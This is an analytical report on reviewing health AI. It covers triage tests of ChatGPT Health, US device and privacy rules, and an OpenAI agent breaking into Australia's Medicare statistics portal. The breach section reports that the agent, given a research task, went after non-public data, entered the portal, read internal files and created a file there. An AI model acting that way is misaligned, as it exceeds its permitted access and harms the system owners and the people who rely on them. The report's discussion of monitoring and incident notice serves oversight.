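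They also argued that real patients give messier information, so the true error rate was probably higher. Their results only partly support this. ChatGPT Health was more accurate overall when it had test results, but it never underrated the diabetic emergency when given symptoms alone, and underrated it in five of 16 responses when also given laboratory values. Those values were only moderately abnormal, which seems to have led it to rate the case as less urgent.

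Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same 60 cases, without the variations in race, sex and so on, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed the wording and the required answer format but kept the medical facts. A doctor checked that the rewritten messages had not changed the urgency of the cases.

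| Message and form of answer | All cases, acceptable answers | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This does not show that natural conversation eliminates the problem. An earlier version of the paper suggested something like that, but the researchers withdrew the claim after this larger test. Free text gave the worst result for emergencies, though all of the free-text answers rated "too low" told the patient to get medical help soon, typically the same day. Many also told the patient to go straight to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned. The researchers had instructed the two AI judges to ignore those conditions, and the judges scored the answers as advice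 to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

In 60% of all the free-text answers, the advice on whether to seek urgent care depended on something the model did not know, such as the patient's blood sugar. In a real conversation, the patient could reply with that information, but a test that stops after one message scores the model's first question as if it were its final advice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also questioned one of the answers treated as correct. The doctor who checked a sample of responses did not think the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. Three other doctors and a set of guidelines supported the original answer, but asthma produced most of the failures, so the overall result depends heavily on whether that answer is right.

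The critics could not get ChatGPT Health where they worked, so they tested the underlying models instead. This leaves a large gap in their criticism, which they acknowledge, because a product's instructions and safeguards can make it behave differently from the underlying model. The crisis message seems to be one of these safeguards, so testing a bare model would not show whether it appears. Their results also don't explain why adding blood tests made the message disappear.

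The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in real emergencies, and Ramaswamy and colleagues had called their work a stress test. The test was still useful because five people with ordinary accounts found a serious inconsistency in the crisis messages within weeks of launch. OpenAI could have run the same comparison before launch.

### Have newer models done better?

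OpenAI's second point, that it keeps updating the model, is true but only partly reassuring. On the original prompts, the six newer models gave acceptable answers 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions of the cases. On the four emergency versions, the newer models underestimated the urgency in 16.7% of responses, while ChatGPT Health did so in one of its four. With so few emergencies, this difference is not evidence of an improvement.

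Updates can also make a model worse at a particular task. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) compared older and newer versions of several chatbots. Overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for Google's Gemini Pro and 6.8 for xAI's Grok, but fell by 5.4 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 2.7 for GPT-5. Despite this gain, Gemini Pro became slightly less likely to recognise an emergency.

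The chatbots did fairly well on psychiatric emergencies. They rated 23 of 415 (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, though the true rate could plausibly be from 1.8% to 15.9%. In all 23, they still recommended an urgent assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

Both retests are already out of date, because neither included the models in use by the July launch, GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users. OpenAI says these models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care. That may well be right, but the evidence is OpenAI's own. Hospitals had the same difficulty with Epic's sepsis model, although chatbots change much faster.

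Sumant Ranji, a patient safety specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that these systems should be judged by how they perform when patients use them for triage. He cites a randomised study of the general public by Bean, Payne and colleagues, in which people using chatbots judged medical scenarios no better than people using their usual sources, although the chatbots did well when tested alone. Participants left out important details or misunderstood the advice. Jordan Dale, the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, is also concerned about missing context, Benton (2026) reports in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*. He wants patients to use ChatGPT Health and then show their doctor the chat.

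### When do American device rules apply?

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on two kinds of software that the usual device rules may not cover.

The general wellness guidance covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, such as sleep trackers. The clinical decision support guidance covers some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis for its recommendations themselves. A tool like ChatGPT for Clinicians might qualify for the decision-support exemption, which does not extend to software that advises patients.

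ChatGPT Health therefore falls between the two. Explaining how exercise affects someone's sleep is probably wellness advice, but telling a person with asthma whether to go to hospital is not, and no professional checks what ChatGPT Health tells them. The FDA has long chosen not to enforce the device rules against some simple symptom checkers, which gives OpenAI another possible argument.

OpenAI's main protection is its statement that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". This matters because the rules depend on intended use, but the FDA can also look at how a company promotes its product. OpenAI's January announcement said that doctors had shaped how urgently ChatGPT Health encourages people to see a clinician, and HealthBench scores models on whether they refer emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such products work as triage tools regardless of the disclaimer.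 That seems to describe accurately how people use them, but it does not settle their legal status.

If ChatGPT Health stays outside the device rules, OpenAI does not have to show the FDA any test results before it releases a new version. Those rules would then cover some hospital alerts that trained nurses read, but not a chatbot advising a patient alone at home.

### Which privacy rules apply?

HIPAA generally does not protect records once a patient has sent them to this kind of app, and OpenAI does not offer a business associate agreement for the consumer product, according to its help page. It does offer versions for hospitals and clinicians that support HIPAA compliance. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen warns in *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (Harvard Law Today, 2026) that sharing medical records with AI can expose people to new risks.

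Roya News' *ChatGPT launches new "health" feature* reports a warning from Crawford, a privacy advocate, that companies not bound by privacy protections will collect, share and use people's health data. OpenAI is subject to some rules. The FTC could act against it for broken privacy promises or under the Health Breach Notification Rule, as it did with GoodRx, and some states have their own health data laws. But these rules mostly punish a company after it has misused data. None required outside approval for the July change that let ChatGPT use medical records in ordinary chats.

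OpenAI's announcement did not explain why the launch left out the UK and most of Europe. Roya News attributes the gap to strict local data laws, which is plausible. To launch the product in Britain, OpenAI would almost certainly have to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any patient connected a record.

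## What does the OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal add?

In the earlier cases, reviews were due when a hospital shared records or when somebody began to use a product. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by itself) broke into an Australian government health website during the company's own training and evaluation. No hospital had given OpenAI data, and OpenAI had not released the model. The direct harm seems to have been small, but a review before release would have come too late to prevent it.

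### What the agent reached

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. At around 4–5am on 19 June it got into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Reports that give the date as 18 June probably use American time.

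OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file there. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or login details, deleted data or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence so far that the agent had accessed personal information, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

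OpenAI later said more firmly that the agent had accessed no personal health records. That is plausible because the portal exists to publish statistics, but the government has not published its own findings. OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

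### How long it took Australians to find out

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security agency | 88 |
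| 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know that its agent had breached the Medicare portal. It found the breach when it searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July. Services Australia does not seem to have noticed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it might never have been discovered without the company's email. OpenAI deserves some credit for searching its records and reporting what it found.

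The next 29 days are harder to defend, because OpenAI knew about the breach and Services Australia did not. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but while it waited, the portal still had a weakness that somebody else could have found. Many of the companies and hospitals in the earlier cases had instead acted before they knew enough. Kwon accepted that it was "better to inform even with partial information".

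OpenAI also sent the email to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that, according to Kwon, staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. That would make more sense for an ordinary software bug than for a company's own system breaking into a government website, especially when the company's leaders had other ways to reach the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting.

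OpenAI already knew that late notice was a problem. By 5 August, when Willison (2026) quoted from it, OpenAI had published a post about accidents during outside companies' security tests, which promised "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". The promise was about outside testers, but OpenAI should have realised that victims of its own tests needed prompt notice too.

Around the time of the email, OpenAI also faced questions about why it had discussed another incident, involving a wiki, only after Reuters reported it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports the company's reply that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour by AI. That's a fair point about odd behaviour that stays inside a lab, but a weak excuse for not telling a website's owner that an agent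 has broken into the site.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). That is easy for a competitor to say, since Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, though its agents had hacked other organisations' websites.

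### Would health privacy law have required faster notice?

Breach-notification laws set different deadlines. Article 33 of the UK GDPR gives a controller 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the ICO, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. HIPAA gives a hospital up to 60 days from discovery to tell patients, and gives its contractors the same time to tell the hospital. The rule that the FTC used against GoodRx also sets a 60-day limit. Australia's Privacy Act gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach. If serious harm is likely, the organisation must then notify the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable.

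If the same deadlines had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, the 29 days it took would have missed the British deadline by nearly four weeks, met the American one, and fallen just within the Australian assessment period. But HIPAA also counts a breach as discovered on the day an organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. If reasonable diligence includes watching what an agent does, the American period would have started on 19 June, and OpenAI would have missed that deadline too, having taken 83 days.

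None of these deadlines seems to have applied. They cover personal information, and on the evidence so far the agent took none. They also put the duty on the organisation that holds the data. Even if the agent had copied patient records from the portal, Services Australia would have had the first duty to notify people, and it did not know about the breach. The laws were not written for cases where the intruder is a large company that has a security team and has to apologise publicly.

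Existing law may cover more of this than AI companies assume. Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, said companies calling for new rules "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already" and had largely ignored how cybersecurity frameworks apply to them. But she was speaking generally, and White does not report her naming a deadline that OpenAI had missed.

A deadline for reporting breaches by AI agents would need to start from the unauthorised access, whether or not the agent took personal data. An agent could disrupt a hospital's appointment system without opening any patient records, and the hospital would need to know within hours.

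### The government's own delays

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and did not read the email until Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Its security staff began checking the report on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security, the same day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

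OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security teams and provide evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese said the company took "way too long" to inform the government and called its use of a public mailbox unacceptable. He was right about the delay, but his government had set up that mailbox to receive warnings about its websites. A serious warning from a criminal's victim or an outside researcher would presumably have waited just as long.

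The government announced the breach publicly 14 days after the email, whereas OpenAI took at least 29 days to send that email after documenting the breach. The government reasonably spent some of those 14 days confirming the report and fixing the portal. In November, Marles said the government's review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". That is hard to reconcile with the agency learning about the breach from the company responsible.

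### What a check before internal use could have examined

OpenAI said the agent ran on an internal-only model that lacked the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). A review tied to release would have come months later, after the model had already used real websites, and would have examined a different version. Even deciding not to release the model would not have protected the portal.

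A lab can have good reasons to run a model without its safeguards, such as learning what it can do. But it can often run these tests on copies of websites, much as the Royal Free could have used mock data for some of its tests. If the model has to use the live internet, somebody should first check four things.

The first is network access. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had meant to keep one of its tests off the internet but set it up wrongly. The name of the fictional target happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real website. A simple check of the connection would have prevented that attack but not the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had given the agent an internet research task. The reviewer would have had to ask whether saved copies of public pages could replace internet access.

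The lab should also decide which sites the agent may use and what it may do there. A list of approved sites would not have been enough on its own, because a list for research into Australian medical spending would probably have included the Medicare statistics portal. The lab would also have had to limit the agent to what the portal offers the public and enforce that limit with a technical control, since an instruction to the agent might not have worked.

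Live monitoring would have had the best chance of preventing the breach. The agent failed to get into one government agency's data before it got into another's, so a monitor that stopped it after the first attempt would have protected Medicare. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Infosecurity Magazine that if a lab with OpenAI's resources can't see its own agent probing another organisation's system, other companies should assume they can't either. Sharma is in the security business, but the 54 days support the warning.

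Finally, a named person at the lab should be responsible for telling anyone the agent affects, with a deadline and a list of people to call. This could have removed most of the 29 days and some of the time the email spent in the wrong inbox, though it would not have stopped the agent.

A committee couldn't read billions of runs, so it would have to approve a type of task with a particular kind of access. That kind of approval can turn out too broad, as it did with Foresight, so the lab would need to repeat the review whenever it gave agents new access or a more capable model.

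### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI apologised on 28 September for both the access and its response, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and give them regular updates. It was also reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 and adding monitoring while it trains new models. White reports that OpenAI is introducing an "immediate intervention" system for agents that turn out to be capable of unauthorised actions.

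These changes address the right problems. Monitoring during training should help OpenAI discover a breach sooner, and immediate notice should remove the delay between discovering it and reporting it. But both are still the company's own promises, and outsiders can't yet tell how often the monitoring works.

The search through past runs also gives an idea of the problem's scale. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. It said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised processors. Monitoring agents as they work would also be expensive, but it could stop some of the incidents that the company now finds only afterwards.

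OpenAI was drafting a framework for reporting such incidents in early September, before the Medicare breach became public. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have since told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### What Australia plans to require

The government announced a rapid review on the day it disclosed the breach. In its *Terms of Reference*, the prime minister's department (PM&C) asked officials to consider reporting duties, how agencies escalate incidents, what AI companies must share and whether existing offences are adequate. The government also ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

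On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as agents' cyber incidents. The recommendation is only to consider such reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

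Ministers have described in more detail the law they plan to introduce in 2027. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents to the government quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people with the skills to do this work.

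The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it does not take reasonable steps to stop it. As described, the offence would not depend on whether the company had released the model, so it could cover an internal agent. Much would depend on what counts as reasonable steps, but live monitoring and checks on an agent's access would be obvious candidates.

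The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons. Some secrecy is understandable in a report on weaknesses in government systems. But Services Australia helped with the review even though its own handling of the email was part of the problem. Without the full report, outsiders cannot judge how frankly officials assessed that handling.

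Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. In September, Albanese said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. In November, a reporter asked him whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. He called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor.

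## Can these reviews scale to general-purpose AI?

A general-purpose AI model is harder to review than a kidney app because it has no single purpose, no defined group of patients to test it on, and may change within a month. Reviewers can still assess particular things a lab does with the model, such as connecting it to hospital records. Ruling out rare mistakes is much harder, because a chatbot could complete 960 medical tests without a failure and still mishandle thousands of emergencies in every million.

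### A model without a stated purpose

Much of the ICO's case against the Royal Free depended on knowing what the project was for. The hospital was testing a kidney app, so Elizabeth Denham could ask whether the tests needed 1.6 million records. A lab training a model on text from across the internet can't answer that kind of question, because nobody knows in advance which page will help with which request.

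*ICO issues report on agentic AI* (SCL, 2026) summarises a January 2026 ICO report on AI systems that use tools to carry out open-ended tasks. Among the risks the ICO listed was that organisations would set their purposes "too broadly" to cover whatever an agent might do. The Royal Free's first contract with DeepMind, in 2015, did not involve agents but also set its purposes too broadly.

In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO, a data protection regulator, says organisations should state a separate purpose for each stage, such as developing a system and running it. That purpose then limits which data they can use. Organisations should not let an agent see information "just because it might be useful in the future". An agent that books clinic appointments needs a calendar and the patient's contact details, but not blood results. The ICO compares this to the principle of least privilege,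 under which employees get only the access their jobs require.

Some of the people the ICO consulted liked this approach and suggested that users could grant more access once an agent had proved reliable. Others wanted agents to have more information from the start because it helps them perform better. Both groups have a point, but an agent that starts with limited access is much easier to review.

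Health data adds another difficulty because an agent can infer it. For example, an agent asked to plan meals from someone's old shopping receipts might infer that they have diabetes. The organisation running the agent would then hold health data it never asked for. The ICO expects organisations to check beforehand whether this could happen. If it could, they must either have a legal condition for using the data and make people aware of it, or restrict the agent's ability to make such inferences.

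Training is harder to fit into the law. In 2025, the ICO began supervising 11 AI developers, which it chose for their UK market share, risk of breaking the rules and use of higher-risk training data. By October 2026, ten had changed their practices or promised to, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). The ICO paused this work with the eleventh, xAI, because it had opened a formal investigation into the Grok chatbot.

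Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of a model's development. Apple said it would add the purposes of its training data and its exclusion filters to its documents. These changes should help people understand what the companies do, but they don't narrow the purpose of training.

The ICO also admitted that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law, and said it was raising the problem with the government (Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*). It is unusual for a regulator to accept that a whole industry has trouble complying. By contrast, the ICO told the Royal Free to find a proper legal basis for its project.

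The GDPR bans processing health data unless one of the conditions in Article 9 is met. Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that none of these conditions fits model development neatly. The European Data Protection Board has proposed that, in some cases, the ban might not apply to health data a developer collects unintentionally. The processing would have to resemble a search engine's, the collection would have to be hard to foresee, and the developer would have to stop the data from spreading. The proposal would not help a lab that deliberately takes records from a hospital.

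The best reply to the purpose problem is that products have purposes even if models don't. OpenAI built a connection between ChatGPT and hospital records, so it must have had some idea of what people would do with the records, and a DPIA could start with those expected uses. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal also had a stated task, researching medical spending, and a reviewer could have asked what access the task required.

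The ICO seems to agree that open-ended systems are no excuse. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said in a statement that an agent's autonomy does not excuse "poor compliance" (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). The ICO has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents, and it took evidence on agents until 20 November. In May it said it would write a code of practice on AI and dedicated guidance on agents (ICO, 2026), but for now developers are still working mostly from its early thoughts.

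### How many tests would be enough?

Nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model, but reviewers can rank uses by how much harm a wrong answer could do. They can then test advice on strokes, drug doses and suicidal thoughts before explanations of cholesterol. The categories overlap, but ranking them is still a workable way to choose what to test first.

Even a single use can require a huge number of tests. Suppose a lab gives its chatbot *n* emergency scenarios and it handles every one correctly. Let *p* be the share of all emergencies that it would get wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

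(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, a perfect score would happen less than one time in 20.

The ChatGPT Health test used 60 written cases, or vignettes, each in 16 variations. A hypothetical test of the same size might use only emergencies and find no failures.

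If all 960 responses were independent, the bound would be 3/960, or 0.31%. But changing a patient's race or sex may have almost no effect on the answer. In that case, asking 16 times is a lot like asking once. If only the 60 vignettes are independent, the bound is 3/60, or 5%.

| Independent tests, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million emergency queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
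| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 960 | 0.31% | about 3,100 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 |

The right figure for such a test would probably be between the first two rows. A standard survey-statistics formula divides the 960 responses by 1 + 15*r*, where *r* is the correlation between answers to variations of the same vignette. If *r* is 0.5, the 960 responses are worth about 113 independent ones, and the bound is 2.7%, or 27,000 failures per million. Even counting the 60 vignettes as independent could be too generous, because they were two versions each of 30 scenarios. With 30 independent units, the bound rises to about 10%.

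All of this rests on some generous assumptions:

- The scenarios are a random sample of the emergencies that people really bring to the chatbot. Researchers normally choose them by hand.
- The lab tests the same product that people use, with the same instructions and safeguards.
- Users describe their symptoms as fully as the scenarios do.
- The marking is correct, so no dangerous answer passes.

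If any of these is wrong, the true failure rate could be above the bound. It could also be below it, or even zero. A bad answer doesn't always harm someone, since many people with crushing chest pain will call an ambulance whatever a chatbot tells them.

Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent tests without a failure. If a doctor took ten minutes to write and check each scenario, that would be 50,000 hours of work, or nearly 30 years for one person working full-time. A single failure would raise the number of tests needed to roughly 474,000.

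That standard is probably too strict for most purposes, and a hospital would probably struggle to prove that its triage nurses meet it. A bound of 1 in 1,000 needs only 3,000 tests, fewer than the number of conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's publicly available health benchmark. A lab could run that many tests for each emergency in which a few hours' delay can kill. It could also report how many independent cases it used, so that readers would not mistake 60 vignettes for 960.

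### Models that keep changing

A perfect score applies only to the version that was tested. American device regulation already handles updates through the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA explains in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the plan, the maker of an AI device describes the changes it expects to make and how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one, though other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

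This suits a product like a sepsis alert. Its maker could plan to retrain the model on each hospital's patients once a year and release the new version only if it caught at least as many cases as the old one with no more false alarms.

A frontier lab would struggle to write such a plan because it often replaces the whole model and can't list everything that will be different about the next one. A new model might be better at recognising a heart attack but worse at recognising someone at risk of suicide. Some chatbots got worse at psychiatric triage from one version to the next.

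But the lab could specify the tests in advance instead of the changes to the model. It would commit to running the same health tests on every new model, with a minimum score for each kind of emergency so that a good average couldn't hide a dangerous drop. Until a new model passed, the older one would keep answering health questions. Some of the tests would have to stay secret so that the lab couldn't train the model to pass them.

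The plan would also have to cover the product around the model. In July and September 2026, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT uses medical records. These changes did not require a new model, so a plan that covered only model updates would have missed them.

The bigger limitation is that change control plans exist only for products that go through device review, and OpenAI's consumer health product may not have to. A lab could still publish a similar plan voluntarily, and outsiders could then at least check whether it had followed its own rules.

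### The lab, the supplier and the hospital

The Royal Free and DeepMind argued with their critics for years about who controlled the patients' data, even though only two organizations were involved. General-purpose AI usually adds a third. Suppose a start-up sells a hospital a tool that writes discharge letters using a frontier lab's model, and a letter leaves out a patient's blood thinner. The start-up blames a change in the model, the lab replies that it never tested the model for discharge letters, and the hospital says it relied on both of them.

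The ICO counts this kind of confusion about who in the supply chain is the controller and who is the processor among the new risks of agentic AI. It insists that somebody remains responsible. Developers and users may not fully control what an agent does, but they still decide whether to use it and how much risk to accept. The ICO also says suppliers should have good governance in place before a sale and make sure the system suits the customer's tasks.

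It makes sense to give each check to whoever has the information for it. The lab knows when the model will change. The start-up controls the instructions and which records the tool can see. The hospital knows its own patients and can run the tool silently before anyone relies on it. The lab can change the product overnight, yet it might do neither of the two clinical risk assessments that NHS rules require, because those would fall to the start-up and the hospital.

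A contract could fill part of this gap by requiring the lab to warn the start-up before changing the model and to keep the old version available long enough for retesting. The start-up would pass the results to the hospital. This is ordinary practice for plenty of software, and it doesn't require the lab to understand discharge letters.

These reviews require the parties to describe their own work accurately. NHS England misdescribed its suppliers' access in the data protection impact assessment for the Federated Data Platform, and a hospital would find it even harder to check the work of a lab it deals with only through a chain of contracts. The hospital should at least be able to see which model version produced each letter.

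### What the labs' safety frameworks cover

Frontier labs already have a type of review that doesn't depend on a model's purpose. Under their safety frameworks, they assess what a model can do and require stronger safeguards as its more dangerous abilities improve. They don't have to list every use, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whatever its maker intended.

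The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers similar dangers, as well as harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also focuses on catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and AI that rapidly speeds up its own development.

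None of these makes patient privacy or ordinary clinical mistakes a main category. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bad medical advice could conceivably kill or gravely injure thousands if enough people followed it. But it would harm them one at a time over months or years, whereas the framework is designed for harms that are new and either sudden or irreversible.

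Leaving out ordinary medical errors is reasonable for a document about catastrophes, and adding every one might make it useless. But this omission means a model can pass its lab's main safety review without anyone having checked whether it tells people having asthma attacks to go to hospital. The frameworks are more relevant to the Medicare breach because they track hacking ability. To prevent a similar breach, though, a lab would have to apply the safeguards while still testing the model internally.

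The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is similar but somewhat broader. Labs can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, requires labs to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Labs must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and the code mentions privacy as an example.

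A lab that took this seriously could decide that a popular chatbot's medical advice was a risk to public health and test it accordingly, though the code doesn't require it to. The code does require labs to report serious incidents in which a model has led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, but those reports come only after someone has been hurt and the harm has been traced to the model.

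| Review | Starts from | Covers privacy? | Covers clinical mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' safety frameworks | Dangerous capabilities | Not as a main category | Not as a main category |
| EU code, safety chapter | Large-scale risks | Possibly | Possibly before release; serious harm afterwards |
| DPIA | Use of personal data | Yes | Only partly |
| Medical device review | The maker's intended use | Not mainly | Yes |

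The first two reviews scale best to general-purpose models but cover health the least. The other two cover health well, but start from a particular use of the system.

### Review at the point of use

A hospital can check a discharge-letter tool without testing the underlying model on unrelated tasks such as writing poetry. That makes review by sector practical. Health and financial regulators each handle uses in their own field, where they already know what a serious mistake looks like.

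Hospitals could share the results of one good test of a common tool to learn its main weaknesses, and each could then do a smaller check on its own patients. They still need the local check, since Epic's first sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more complicated patients.

Sector review is less useful when someone asks a chatbot for health advice at home, because no hospital runs a silent trial and no buyer demands the results. In practice, only the lab can test the product before release, unless a health regulator decides that the product is a medical device.

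### Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah has tried letting AI do a narrow medical job under special rules. Its Office of AI Policy can give a company a one- to three-year exemption if current state law has no good route for its product. In October 2026, Utah allowed Nolla Health to use AI to issue first-time acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

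The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

By the rule of three, if the first 100 patients have one prescription each and the physician finds no serious mistakes, the upper bound on the AI's rate of serious mistakes is roughly 3%. After 500 such patients, it is roughly 0.6%. That may well be low enough for acne cream, but it is far too high for insulin, where a wrong dose can kill. A state that adopts the scheme for other drugs should therefore not reuse these sample sizes.

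In an older Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one of them found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

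The 97% figure is generous because it counts a case as a success even if the two physicians disagreed. The sample was also small and the physicians worked with Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The AI also erred by being too cautious. Physicians thought 31% of the cases it declined to renew should not have been held up.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the results. That would be a natural use of them, but, as with any other update, the physicians would have reviewed only the earlier, more cautious version. Their agreement with that version is little evidence about the renewals that only the new one would approve, so the company should go back to checking every case of that kind for a while.

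Utah has at least been patient with its pilot, which after seven months was still in its first phase, with a clinician authorising every request. Reports differ on what comes next. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. The difference matters because a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any given bad renewal.

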